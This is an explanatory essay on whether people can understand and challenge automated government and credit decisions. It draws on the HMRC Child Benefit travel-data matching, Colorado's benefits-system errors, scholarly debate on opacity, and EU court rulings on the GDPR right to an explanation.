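# Whether citizens can understand the decisions of AI-administered government

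## What it means for a citizen to understand an automated decision

Public authorities use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets a benefit or a visa and who owes tax. Lenders use it to decide who may borrow. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. A 2001 Australian law let computer programs make social security decisions, and the country's Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise something similar. Software may well have made such decisions quicker or more consistent. It is more difficult to establish whether it has also made them harder for the people affected to understand and challenge.

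In November 2024 Canada's immigration department refused a visitor visa to an Iranian man who wanted to see his common-law spouse and their children in Vancouver. The letter cited the regulation requiring officers to be satisfied that a visitor will leave at the end of the stay, and it gave three reasons: he had no significant family ties outside Canada, he had significant family ties inside it, and the purpose of his visit did not fit a temporary stay. His application had listed two parents and four siblings in Iran. The officer's file notes were short and used stock wording. He challenged the refusal, but Canada's Federal Court (2026) upheld it in March 2026. The judge found the decision brief but reasonable, and noted that officers who handle so many applications need not write perfect reasons.

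An applicant who receives a letter like this needs to know whether software played any part, what data went into the decision, what rule was applied, who is responsible for the result, and how to challenge it. This letter named the rule and gave reasons of a sort, and an officer took responsibility for it. The judgment contains nothing about software, and three reasons of this kind would read the same whether or not a program had sorted, scored or summarised the file before the officer opened it.

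Canada's government requires departments to answer much the same questions when they use higher-impact software to help refuse someone a benefit or service. Under the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must explain the software's role, the data and their source, the criteria, the output and the main factors behind the decision, and they must mention any recourse. The list does not include who is responsible. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires a law that authorises automated decisions to nominate a person, by position or title, who holds ultimate responsibility for them.

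Legibility to citizens is the extent to which the people affected by a decision can find out that it exists, how the government body reached it, what data and rules it used, under whose authority it acted, and how to challenge the decision. These people need not be citizens; the visa applicant, for example, was not one. Opacity is the lack of legibility, whether it comes from secrecy, the reader's lack of expertise or the system's complexity.

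The political scientist James C. Scott brought the word "legibility" into political theory in his book *Seeing Like a State*, where it describes the state's view of its people rather than their view of the state. His lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives the example of a road between two Connecticut towns. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Locals understand both names, but an ambulance dispatcher does not, so the state calls it Route 77. Fixed surnames, censuses and property registers did the same for people. They let an outsider identify and count a population, but left out most of what the neighbours knew. Scott mentions delivering welfare benefits as one of the purposes that require such records.

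Scott used "legibility" for the state's ability to read its citizens. Malgieri and Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, apply the word instead to algorithms that the individuals concerned cannot read, and Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses "scrutability" for roughly the inverse of Scott's term. The state's ability to read citizens and their ability to read its decisions are connected because an official record always leaves things out. When it omits something that matters, the person it describes has to see how the state has represented her before she can correct it.

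### Five ways software enters a decision

The simplest automated decisions are fixed-rule calculations. A programmer writes the rule as a series of if-then steps, and the program applies them to the facts of each case. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most automation in Australia's federal government is of this kind, typically working out a payment rate from a formula in legislation. Britain's High Income Child Benefit Charge also follows a fixed rule, taking back some or all of the benefit when the claimant or a partner earns above a threshold (£60,000 in 2024-25). Anyone with the formula and her own figures can redo the calculation, but she will find it much harder to tell whether the code states the law correctly, and a mistake there is repeated in every case. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and still raised unlawful welfare debts.

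Data matching compares two sets of records and flags people whose records disagree. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit and used data matching to look for claimants who had moved abroad. It sent claimants' names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC then opened an enquiry, suspended the payments at once and asked for proof of residence. The passenger data recorded people's intention to travel, so they included people who missed their flights. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border looked as if they had never returned.

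The National Audit Office, the spending watchdog, counted 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout, which began in August 2025, in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). It estimated that in 59 per cent of cases the claimant was eligible or the enquiry was dropped after a check of payroll records. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who took a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, flying out of Heathrow and back into it. HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments.

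Risk scoring replaces the fixed rule with a prediction. Developers fit a model to past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, to find which features went with each outcome. The model gives each new applicant a number or a category, and someone chooses a cut-off. In the standard credit example, a lender automatically refuses online applications that score below the cut-off. Governments also score people for fraud risk, as with the Dutch system SyRI, which a court stopped in 2020. Redoing the calculation helps less here than with a fixed rule, because the reason for a low score is a pattern across other people's cases. The Attorney-General's Department concedes that with machine learning, even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result.

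Triage determines how much attention a case gets, but someone else decides the outcome. In immigration, a program can sort visa applications by complexity before an officer looks at them. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers such sorting when the machine defines the criteria, but not when legislation does (for example, age or province of residence). The applicant doesn't see this sorting. The decision letter gives the officer's reasons, and may give them accurately, but doesn't mention that the program had classified the application as complex.

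Officials can use language models, which are programs that read and generate text, to read a case file or write it up. The Canadian guide and the Australian drafting note both count machine-written summaries for officials as part of automated decision-making. Suppose a program had condensed the visa applicant's file to a page and left out his parents and siblings. The officer would then have given honest but wrong reasons without knowing it. Nothing in the judgment suggests that this happened, but the applicant did complain that the officer had overlooked his family in Iran. An applicant with that complaint about a summarised file needs to see the summary as well as the file.

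Private lenders are included here because their gatekeeping power is similar to a government's, although a refused borrower can try another bank and a taxpayer can't choose another tax office. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a decision whose effect is comparable to a legal one, such as the refusal of a visa or a benefit. Scott also thought large firms simplify people much as states do, except that for a firm the simplification has to be profitable. Lenders have also had duties to explain their decisions for longer than most users of these systems. The US Congress gave rejected credit applicants a right to specific reasons in 1976.

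### Who decided, and what an explanation covers

A decision about a person is automated if software makes it with no meaningful human involvement, and assisted if an official makes it using a score, flag, summary or recommendation from software. "No meaningful human involvement" is the statutory test in Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions has been fully in force since February 2026. Under the ICO's draft guidance, involvement is meaningful only if someone reviews the decision while it can still change, has the authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes account of the data behind it. These conditions apply to every case, so spot checks do not count.

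The line between assisted and automated decisions is less clear in practice. Among the ways software can feed a human decision, the Attorney-General's Department lists one where the computer makes a recommendation and the official approves it with little or no analysis. Such a decision is formally assisted but effectively automated. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently. In the Child Benefit pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs of a job in Britain before anyone's payments stopped, and this alone removed 12 per cent of the matches. For the rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Officials still ran the enquiries, but it is hard to say what they contributed to the decision to suspend payments, so a statement that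 an officer decided can be true and still describe the process poorly.

A system-level explanation covers how a system works in general, including its purpose, data and rules, while an individual explanation covers why a particular person got their result. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* makes a similar distinction between process-based and outcome-based explanations, though its process-based kind focuses more on showing that the organisation governed the system properly. People often need both system-level and individual explanations. "We have no record of your return" is a clear individual explanation, but the father back from Vienna would also need to know about the known gaps in the passenger data, which belong to the system-level explanation, to see that the fault probably lay with the data.

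People can also be told something without understanding it. The ICO mentions fraud detection models that output a distance between one person's transaction history and other people's. A bank could disclose the exact distance without helping the customer understand the decision.

Child Benefit claimants could understand the stated reason, but they lacked contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision, have it reconsidered and get it corrected. After their payments had stopped, those whose trip had been to a country in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions. HMRC took over 22,500 calls about the exercise, and within weeks it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents. That change probably did more for contestability than a better explanation of the matching would have. The *Data (Use and Access)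 Act 2025* also requires separate measures, for significant automated decisions, for giving information, hearing representations, obtaining human intervention and contesting the result.

HMRC had also not made any single senior official responsible for the exercise. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff had agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to drop the upfront payroll check.

### What would show that automation has reduced understanding

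Showing that automation has reduced citizens' understanding of government decisions requires a measure of understanding, a baseline from decisions made by people, and a way to separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes.

Disclosure is a poor measure of understanding, for the reasons above. A better measure is whether affected people can state why they got the result, recognise an error in it, find the right remedy and get a wrong decision reversed. Authorities seldom collect this information. HMRC told the National Audit Office that about 40 per cent of eligible claimants had their payments reinstated automatically by mid-November 2025, but it could not give an average time for reinstatement, and its performance figures mostly tracked compliance. It also said that complaints and compensation had stayed low, with £3,200 paid to 51 people by April 2026. Complaints could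 be low because claimants understood the process or because many gave up.

The choice of baseline matters because human offices were never especially clear. The visa officer's notes were boilerplate, and the court accepted them. Today's software will always look like a decline if it is compared with an imagined official who patiently explains everything. The baseline also changes over time. According to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*, the department has sent officers' notes, sometimes with portions removed, with most temporary-residence refusals since July 2025 and most permanent-residence refusals since May 2026. A refused visitor now gets more explanation than the Iranian applicant's letter gave him in 2024, whatever software the department has adopted since.

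Isolating the effect of the software is even harder, partly because a 70-question form is a burden whether a program or a clerk chose the person who has to fill it in. Between the Child Benefit pilot and the rollout, HMRC also moved the payroll check, lengthened the letter for European travellers and brought in temporary staff. The Home Office matches expanded from one year of possible absences to five, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The share of investigated matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible fell from 54 to 38 per cent. The National Audit Office warns that the two stages are difficult to compare, and HMRC attributes the fall to accepting confirmation by telephone. Both stages used data matching, so even a clean comparison between them would not show how an office without it would perform.

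No single kind of evidence supplies all of this. Theory gives reasons to expect a change in either direction but does not measure it. Law sets a standard for what people should be told but does not show what they were told. Inquiries and audits provide the most detailed accounts of a scheme, but they tend to follow failures and rarely include a baseline. Court cases can force authorities to disclose models and rules they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and they show whether one determined litigant could contest a decision. Published records, such as algorithm registers (public lists of the systems an authority uses), show what people could have read. Technical analysis can test whether an explanation reports what produced a score, and identify what else a person would need to dispute it. Experiments measure understanding directly and can vary the software alone, but they usually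 involve volunteers with no benefits at stake. Surveys mostly measure how well people think they understand. The baseline has to come from studies that compare automated offices with human-run ones, and these help only if both offices handle similar cases and somebody has asked the people affected what they understood.

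## Why automation might make government harder or easier to understand

Scholars were debating whether automation makes government harder or easier to understand before most government offices used machine learning. The older arguments concern ordinary if-then programs, and start with what happens when statutory rules are turned into code.

### Rules rewritten as code

Under American administrative law, an agency that decides one person's case owes that person notice and a chance to be heard. When it makes a rule for everybody, nobody gets an individual hearing, but the agency usually has to publish the proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems decide individual cases and make rules at the same time, without either set of protections.

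She argues that a legal rule can change when a programmer turns it into code, because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than English, programmers seldom know benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code than rules that weigh several factors. The food stamp rules she cites limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The program would apply this shortened rule to everyone, so the agency would in effect have a new rule on which it had never consulted the public. Outsiders could not read the new rule, because the contractors who build these systems usually keep the source code secret.

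Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system, where programmers entered more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Officials reviewed and finalised the results, so these were assisted decisions, but hundreds of thousands of errors still got through. Citron blames people's tendency to trust a computer's answer. Some officials knew about the errors and entered fictitious data to get around them, which probably made the files harder to understand.

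Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. The system does not classify her as homeless, which can reduce her food stamps. The official may have entered the facts wrongly, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded people who stay with relatives. The cause could also be the official's answer to whether she was a "beggar", a question that was in the real system but that no law required. Neither the woman nor the official could find out which, because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. One real family in Colorado received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months.

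The Colorado case doesn't show how often programmers alter rules. Citron calls it a worst-case scenario, though she suspects that less dramatic errors elsewhere survive longer because nobody looks for them. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), attribute such errors mostly to mistake or inattention. Citron also grants that junior officials make up their own policy when official policy is vague, and the public has no say in that either. Nobody has counted the rules that Colorado's caseworkers got wrong before automation.

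Citron could count the 900 rules only because the programmers' release notes recorded the corrections. An office of caseworkers is unlikely to keep such a list of its own misreadings. She also points out that a single correction to the code benefits every later case at almost no cost, although Colorado took about two years to remove the cancer rule after newspapers reported it. Her argument fits fixed-rule systems best, because risk scores usually aren't based on a statutory formula that programmers could mistranslate. It would be much weaker if audits found that code rarely departed from the law, or that human-run offices departed from it just as often.

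### From the caseworker to the system designer

A few years earlier, the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had described a related change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), which traced how the Netherlands awarded student grants. Before computers, officials knew many of the applicants, sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on, and had great freedom to decide how much each student got. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

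Officials who assessed students' applications began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s they were mostly pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, the computer decided applications without them, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Speeding fines changed in a similar way in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate, a central agency's computer issued a fixed fine, and a missing sign was no longer grounds for reducing it.

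According to Bovens and Zouridis, automation moved discretion to the people who design the systems. Designers decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect, and each choice applies to thousands of people. The designers of the student finance system, for example, adopted a reading of the travel-expenses rules that an administrative court later rejected.

Automation can make government easier to understand in some ways and harder in others. A student who lost a grant because an official had noticed his car could not have predicted the decision, and may never have learned the reason. After 1986, he could look up the criteria. Bovens and Zouridis say that such a system can be seen as the high point of rule-bound government, since a program doesn't take into account how an applicant arrived. But citizens cannot phone the designer who decided what counts as a travel expense, and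 the agency that collected speeding fines at first left its phone number off the notice. Bovens and Zouridis accept that a state on this scale can no longer justify every individual decision. They propose that it publish the decision trees and checklists instead, so that citizens and interest groups can check them.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large offices that process routine cases under if-then rules. It does not obviously extend to the Canadian visa officer, whose work was different because he had to judge whether a visitor would go home. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) have since applied the idea to organisations that use data science. The claim would be wrong about any office where caseworkers regularly overrule the program, and its implications for citizens would be less serious where designers published their choices in a form that claimants could use. Partial software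 support may be worse than full support or none. Research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported them, and that most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, divides opacity into secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. Publishing a decision tree helps only if secrecy was the obstacle. A company may choose secrecy to protect a product, and a state may choose it to stop people from gaming a system. The US government would not tell travellers whether they were on its No Fly list, because those on it might then evade the checks. Lack of expertise persists after disclosure, since few people can read code. Complexity comes from learned models, which may combine thousands of features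 in ways that do not match any reasoning a person would recognise, so even a specialist with full access may be unable to give the reason for a result.

Secrecy, claimants' inability to read code, and complexity each need a different remedy. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and a claimant who can't read code may find an adviser who can, but neither helps much with complexity. Colorado's system had the first two problems, but its rules were simple enough that anyone with benefits training could correct them once they were in plain English. Machine learning adds the problem of complexity, and fixed-rule programs are largely free of it.

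Burrell's argument about complexity also depends on the empirical premise that a model has to be complicated to be useful. If a short points table predicted benefit fraud as well as a neural network did, the authority could use the table and the problem would disappear for that task. Some philosophers doubt that "opaque" is the right word. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, which discusses Burrell's definition, holds that such networks are in one sense "not opaque at all". It separates the question of how a trained network reaches a result from the question of how training produced the network. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines a process as opaque when the responsible person cannot follow its steps in time. Opacity then depends partly on how much effort checking takes and whether the output justifies it. The post adds that, by this definition, human minds are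 often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves.

### Machines that outsiders can test

The case for automation starts from the difficulty of knowing why people decide as they do. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) consider the problem of proving discrimination, which requires establishing why a person made a choice. People lie about their motives. They may also not know them, since psychological research suggests that people often choose automatically and put together a reason afterwards. Even an official's sincere account may therefore not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what produced the decision.

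Kleinberg and colleagues admit that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but an investigator can run it. They distinguish the screener, which scores each applicant, from the trainer, which builds the screener using past data and a stated goal. An investigator can find out which data and goal the developers chose, and can put the same applicant through the screener again with one detail changed. Rerunning the screener this way gives a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change.

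Their example is a property company that hires fewer women than men and says it values work experience. If managers hired on general impressions, a court may never learn whether experience was the reason or a pretext. If the company used an algorithm, experts could test it. They might find that it treated otherwise similar men and women alike, but that developers had built it to predict first-year sales, a goal that put women at a disadvantage. They might also find that predicting sales over two years would remove the disadvantage at little cost to the company. The court could then ask the company to defend its choice of goal.

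According to the paper itself, all of this depends on the law requiring organisations to keep every component, including the training data, and to open it for examination. It also says that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives reasons to doubt that this condition holds. Many algorithms are proprietary and hard to scrutinise, and courts have too often refused defendants access to the source code behind the evidence used to convict them. Colorado's system could not have met the condition either, because it kept no case histories.

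The contrast between algorithms and people is also less sharp than Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. Researchers have done something close to experimenting on human decision-makers, which Kleinberg and colleagues say outsiders can't do. The business school Chicago Booth describes a study that gave half of a set of résumés white-sounding names and the other half African American-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks. Such an experiment reveals a pattern across many applications but can't show why one manager rejected one applicant, so algorithms keep an advantage there.

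The more serious limit for citizens is that Kleinberg and colleagues' argument concerns what experts can understand. It covers screening decisions, such as hiring, admissions and pre-trial detention, and courts with expert witnesses. Experts could understand a scoring model thoroughly while the people it scored did not know it existed. The argument therefore supports a claim about detecting unfairness, and even that claim would fail if investigators with full access still couldn't trace a disparity to its source.

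### How much explanation to ask of a machine

The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that government agencies could use machine learning within existing US law. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they distinguished "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what information government holds and what it does, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires government to justify its actions. The law has never required complete transparency of either kind. They argue that an agency can give adequate reasons by stating the algorithm's goal, describing the data and showing that the system performs well on tests, without explaining how the mathematics produced each result.

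Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, starts out more worried but reaches a similar position. He thinks that people who can't follow the reasons for a decision will see it as arbitrary even when it is accurate, and he treats opacity as a defect in the state's authority. Where a full individual explanation of every output isn't feasible, though, he would accept published principles saying what the system is and isn't trying to do, short plain-language letters for serious decisions, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed.

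It is a prediction that courts will accept explanations of this kind, and rulings against well-documented systems would count against it. But a favourable ruling would not show much about whether citizens understand the decisions, because an algorithm could meet the standard that the judge applied in the Canadian visa case without helping the applicant understand the outcome. Coglianese and Lehr's account suits risk scores, where an agency can point to test results. It is less useful to a woman whose benefits have stopped, since she can't tell from the system's good average performance whether her own record contains a mistake.

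Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to a standard that no human official meets. When we ask an official for reasons, we expect her to tell us what she believed and was trying to achieve, not to describe her neurons. They think we should judge explanations from machines at a comparable level, rather than demand to see internal workings that people have never had to show us.

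This argument is persuasive against the view that human officials are transparent, but weaker as a case for holding officials and programs to the same standard of explanation. An official can answer follow-up questions and change her mind when she hears something new. Her misunderstandings usually affect only her own caseload, while an error in a program may affect everyone it handles. A fixed-rule program can also list every step it took with little extra computation, so there is little reason to excuse it just because a caseworker couldn't do the same. The comparison with human officials fits learned models much better.

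Part of the argument is testable. If people affected by a decision spotted errors more often after hearing an official's reasons than after reading an equally detailed explanation from a machine, that would justify holding the machine to a stricter standard, even if we understand little about how the official's brain works.

### Whether understanding is the right aim

Both camps assume that a better explanation would help. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question this in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Disclosure achieves little if nobody who receives it has the power to act on it. An organisation can release so much material that the important part gets lost. An algorithmic system also includes the people who use it and the institutions around it, so someone can inspect the code closely and still not know how the whole system behaves, especially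 if it keeps changing.

Government without algorithms is also hard to understand. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision to the US air quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the agency published a 200-page preamble with it, although the law requires a concise general statement. Each layer of procedure was supposed to make particular decisions easier to review, but together the layers made government harder to follow. Caputo hopes that AI could reverse this by making the state easier to oversee.

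Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale make a more practical objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), a paper about European data protection law. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation leaves individuals to police algorithms, though most lack the time, money or expertise to do so. Online privacy notices also leave people to protect themselves, and people don't read them. Some harms are visible only across a group, so no single person's explanation would reveal them. Edwards and Veale put more hope in assessing systems before use, in certification and in outside bodies that can investigate on everyone's behalf.

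Their main empirical premise is that few people will use explanations effectively. High rates of successful challenge among people who received explanations would count against it, though evidence discussed in a later section suggests that an explanation doesn't help much without the underlying data. HMRC's telephone line for Child Benefit claimants partly supports their view, but claimants knew what to say because HMRC had written to tell them it had no record of their return to the UK. If the letter had said only that their payments were under review, they would not have known what to prove. So even if disclosure often fails on its own, people may still need it.

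The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the fullest defence of explanations in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that institutions owe explanations to people who are under their power and can't easily leave, because those people need what she calls informed self-advocacy to look after their own interests. Someone who knows the rules can plan around them, by saving enough or gathering the right documents. Knowing why she got a result also helps her notice a mistake or unfair treatment and hold the people responsible to account.

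Her claim about what people are owed is moral, but it depends on explanations helping them to plan and to object. How much explanations help depends heavily on the type of system. Parents who know the income threshold for Britain's Child Benefit charge can work out what a pay rise will cost them. A risk score is much less useful for planning, because people can't control some of its factors, such as age, and the developers may retrain the model before a person applies again. With data matching, there may be nothing to plan, so explanations would be useful almost entirely for objecting to past decisions. If people with explanations planned no better and caught no more errors than people without them, this part of her argument would be seriously weakened.

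Abiri gives a separate reason to explain decisions, based on procedural justice research finding that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities give them intelligible reasons. But acceptance is a risky measure of legibility, because a plausible explanation that doesn't report what actually produced the decision might reassure people just as well, and would leave them less likely to notice a mistake.

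### What argument alone cannot settle

Several of these arguments can be true of the same office. After 1990, a Dutch driver caught speeding could look up the fixed fine for her speed. Before then, the outcome had depended partly on the impression she made on a police officer. But she could no longer get anyone to take account of a missing sign. To tell whether drivers overall understood their fines better or worse, someone would have to find out how many knew the rule under each system and how many had an objection that the new system ignored.

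Arguments about learned models also depend on what particular authorities do. Kleinberg and colleagues may be right that an investigator could learn more from a stored model than from a caseworker's testimony, but their argument doesn't show how many authorities store their models or let anyone examine them. Zerilli and colleagues are right that the reasons people give for their decisions can be unreliable, but benefits offices differ in how unreliable those reasons are and in whether claimants can still use them to correct a mistake.

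One disagreement would remain even with good data. If an expert inspectorate corrected more wrong decisions than individual explanations did for the same money, Edwards and Veale would have a strong case for funding it. Vredenburgh could reply that the people affected still had a claim to know why the state had decided as it did, even if it had decided their cases correctly.

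## What the law entitles people to be told

Vredenburgh's argument is about the moral duties institutions have to the people they make decisions about. Their legal duties vary by country and type of institution, and often depend on whether an official took part in the decision. In some places, a claimant has a stronger right to an explanation if a computer refused her claim on its own than if a caseworker approved the computer's recommendation to refuse it.

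### The dispute over Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers both public authorities and companies, and protects people whether or not they are citizens. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her about as seriously. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

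Under Article 15(1)(h), someone who asks an organisation about her data can find out whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about her. If it does, she can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and learn what the processing is likely to mean for her.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights on their own. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore gave nobody a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Their argument rested partly on timing. Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about logic as Article 15, but they cover what an organisation must tell people around the time it obtains their data.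 The organisation usually has not yet decided anything about them, so the phrase there can only mean an explanation of how the system works in general. They saw no reason for the same words to mean more in Article 15.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can use it, for example to contest the decision. Malgieri and Comandé defended their right to legibility against the same sceptical reading. The question was still open in 2025, when *The Right to Explanation*, an article mostly about newer EU legislation, set it aside as contested.

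Both sides could agree on what the text said, but they differed over whether the right to contest a decision is worth anything to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. A second uncertainty, which affected even more people, was whether companies that calculate credit scores made any "decision" at all, since they usually don't lend money.

### When a score is itself a decision

A bank refused a loan to a German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

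If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, nobody had to explain the score. SCHUFA owed the applicant nothing under Article 15(1)(h), and the bank, which had made the decision, generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A German administrative court noticed this gap and referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts.

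In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition, with exceptions, that applies even if the person affected has not objected.

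In its judgment, the CJEU held that any national law authorising automated decisions must provide the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. This matters more to governments than to banks, because Article 22 spells out those rights only for decisions based on contract or consent, whereas a tax or benefits office would normally rely on a law.

The ruling's reach depends on the facts. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how much weight the score carried. A court that found bank staff regularly lending to people with low scores might reach a different result. The case also involved two separate companies. The CJEU did not rule on a fraud score that officials within one authority nearly always follow, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since a routine signature could otherwise take the decision outside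 Article 22.

### The €10 phone contract

The SCHUFA judgment established who must provide the information, but not how much. That question arose in an Austrian case. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, automatically rated her as insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", but she could not work out from this how the score had been produced.

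Although CK had won, Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, to act on it. The city refused on the ground that the company had already done enough. She challenged that refusal in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to hand over.

The expert said the company should disclose the personal data behind each factor in her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex. It should also disclose the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value (an age band, for instance). So that she could check this information, the company should add a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

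She had good reason to want to check, because the information the company had sent her, including the score, indicated very good credit standing. Yet the phone company had refused her based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The CJEU settled the main dispute over Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). It first compared the word "meaningful" across the official languages. The Dutch version suggests that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the English and German that it should be both intelligible and worth having. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the information's purpose, reasoning that people who don't understand why a decision went against them cannot make full use of their rights to comment on it and contest it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a "genuine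 right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

This was close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. It also combines the two kinds of explanation that Wachter and her colleagues had separated, because the person can ask for a system-level explanation and an individual one in the same request.

An organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, so that she can understand which data it used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how it used them. The explanation must be concise and easy to follow, and the organisation cannot refuse to give one because its system is complicated.

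Sending someone the formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand either. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough. CK might learn, for example, whether the result would have been different if she had lived at another address. That would probably be more useful to her than an equation, but it would not help her much if the problem was a mistake in the equation.

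The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain why the favourable result it had sent CK differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract. But the judgment gives her limited means of checking that explanation. The expert had wanted her to have the formula and other people's scores so that she could check it, but the CJEU did not make these a minimum requirement. It confirmed that she can see her own data and check that they are correct. Someone could still receive a short, clear explanation that satisfies the court's description and be unable to tell whether it is true.

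The court's ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this problem. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies where the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of comparison scores would. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not fix the outcome in advance. An official or judge can therefore examine the formula even if the person never sees it, provided she pursues the case that far.

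Companies have a reason to keep matters from reaching that stage. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advised clients to have a simple explanation of the process and the data ready, in the hope that they would not have to disclose technical details. This may well produce more readable letters, but companies can also use those letters to avoid having their models inspected.

The judgment came more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour. The CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute, so her case went back to Vienna.

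### Assisted decisions and the AI Act

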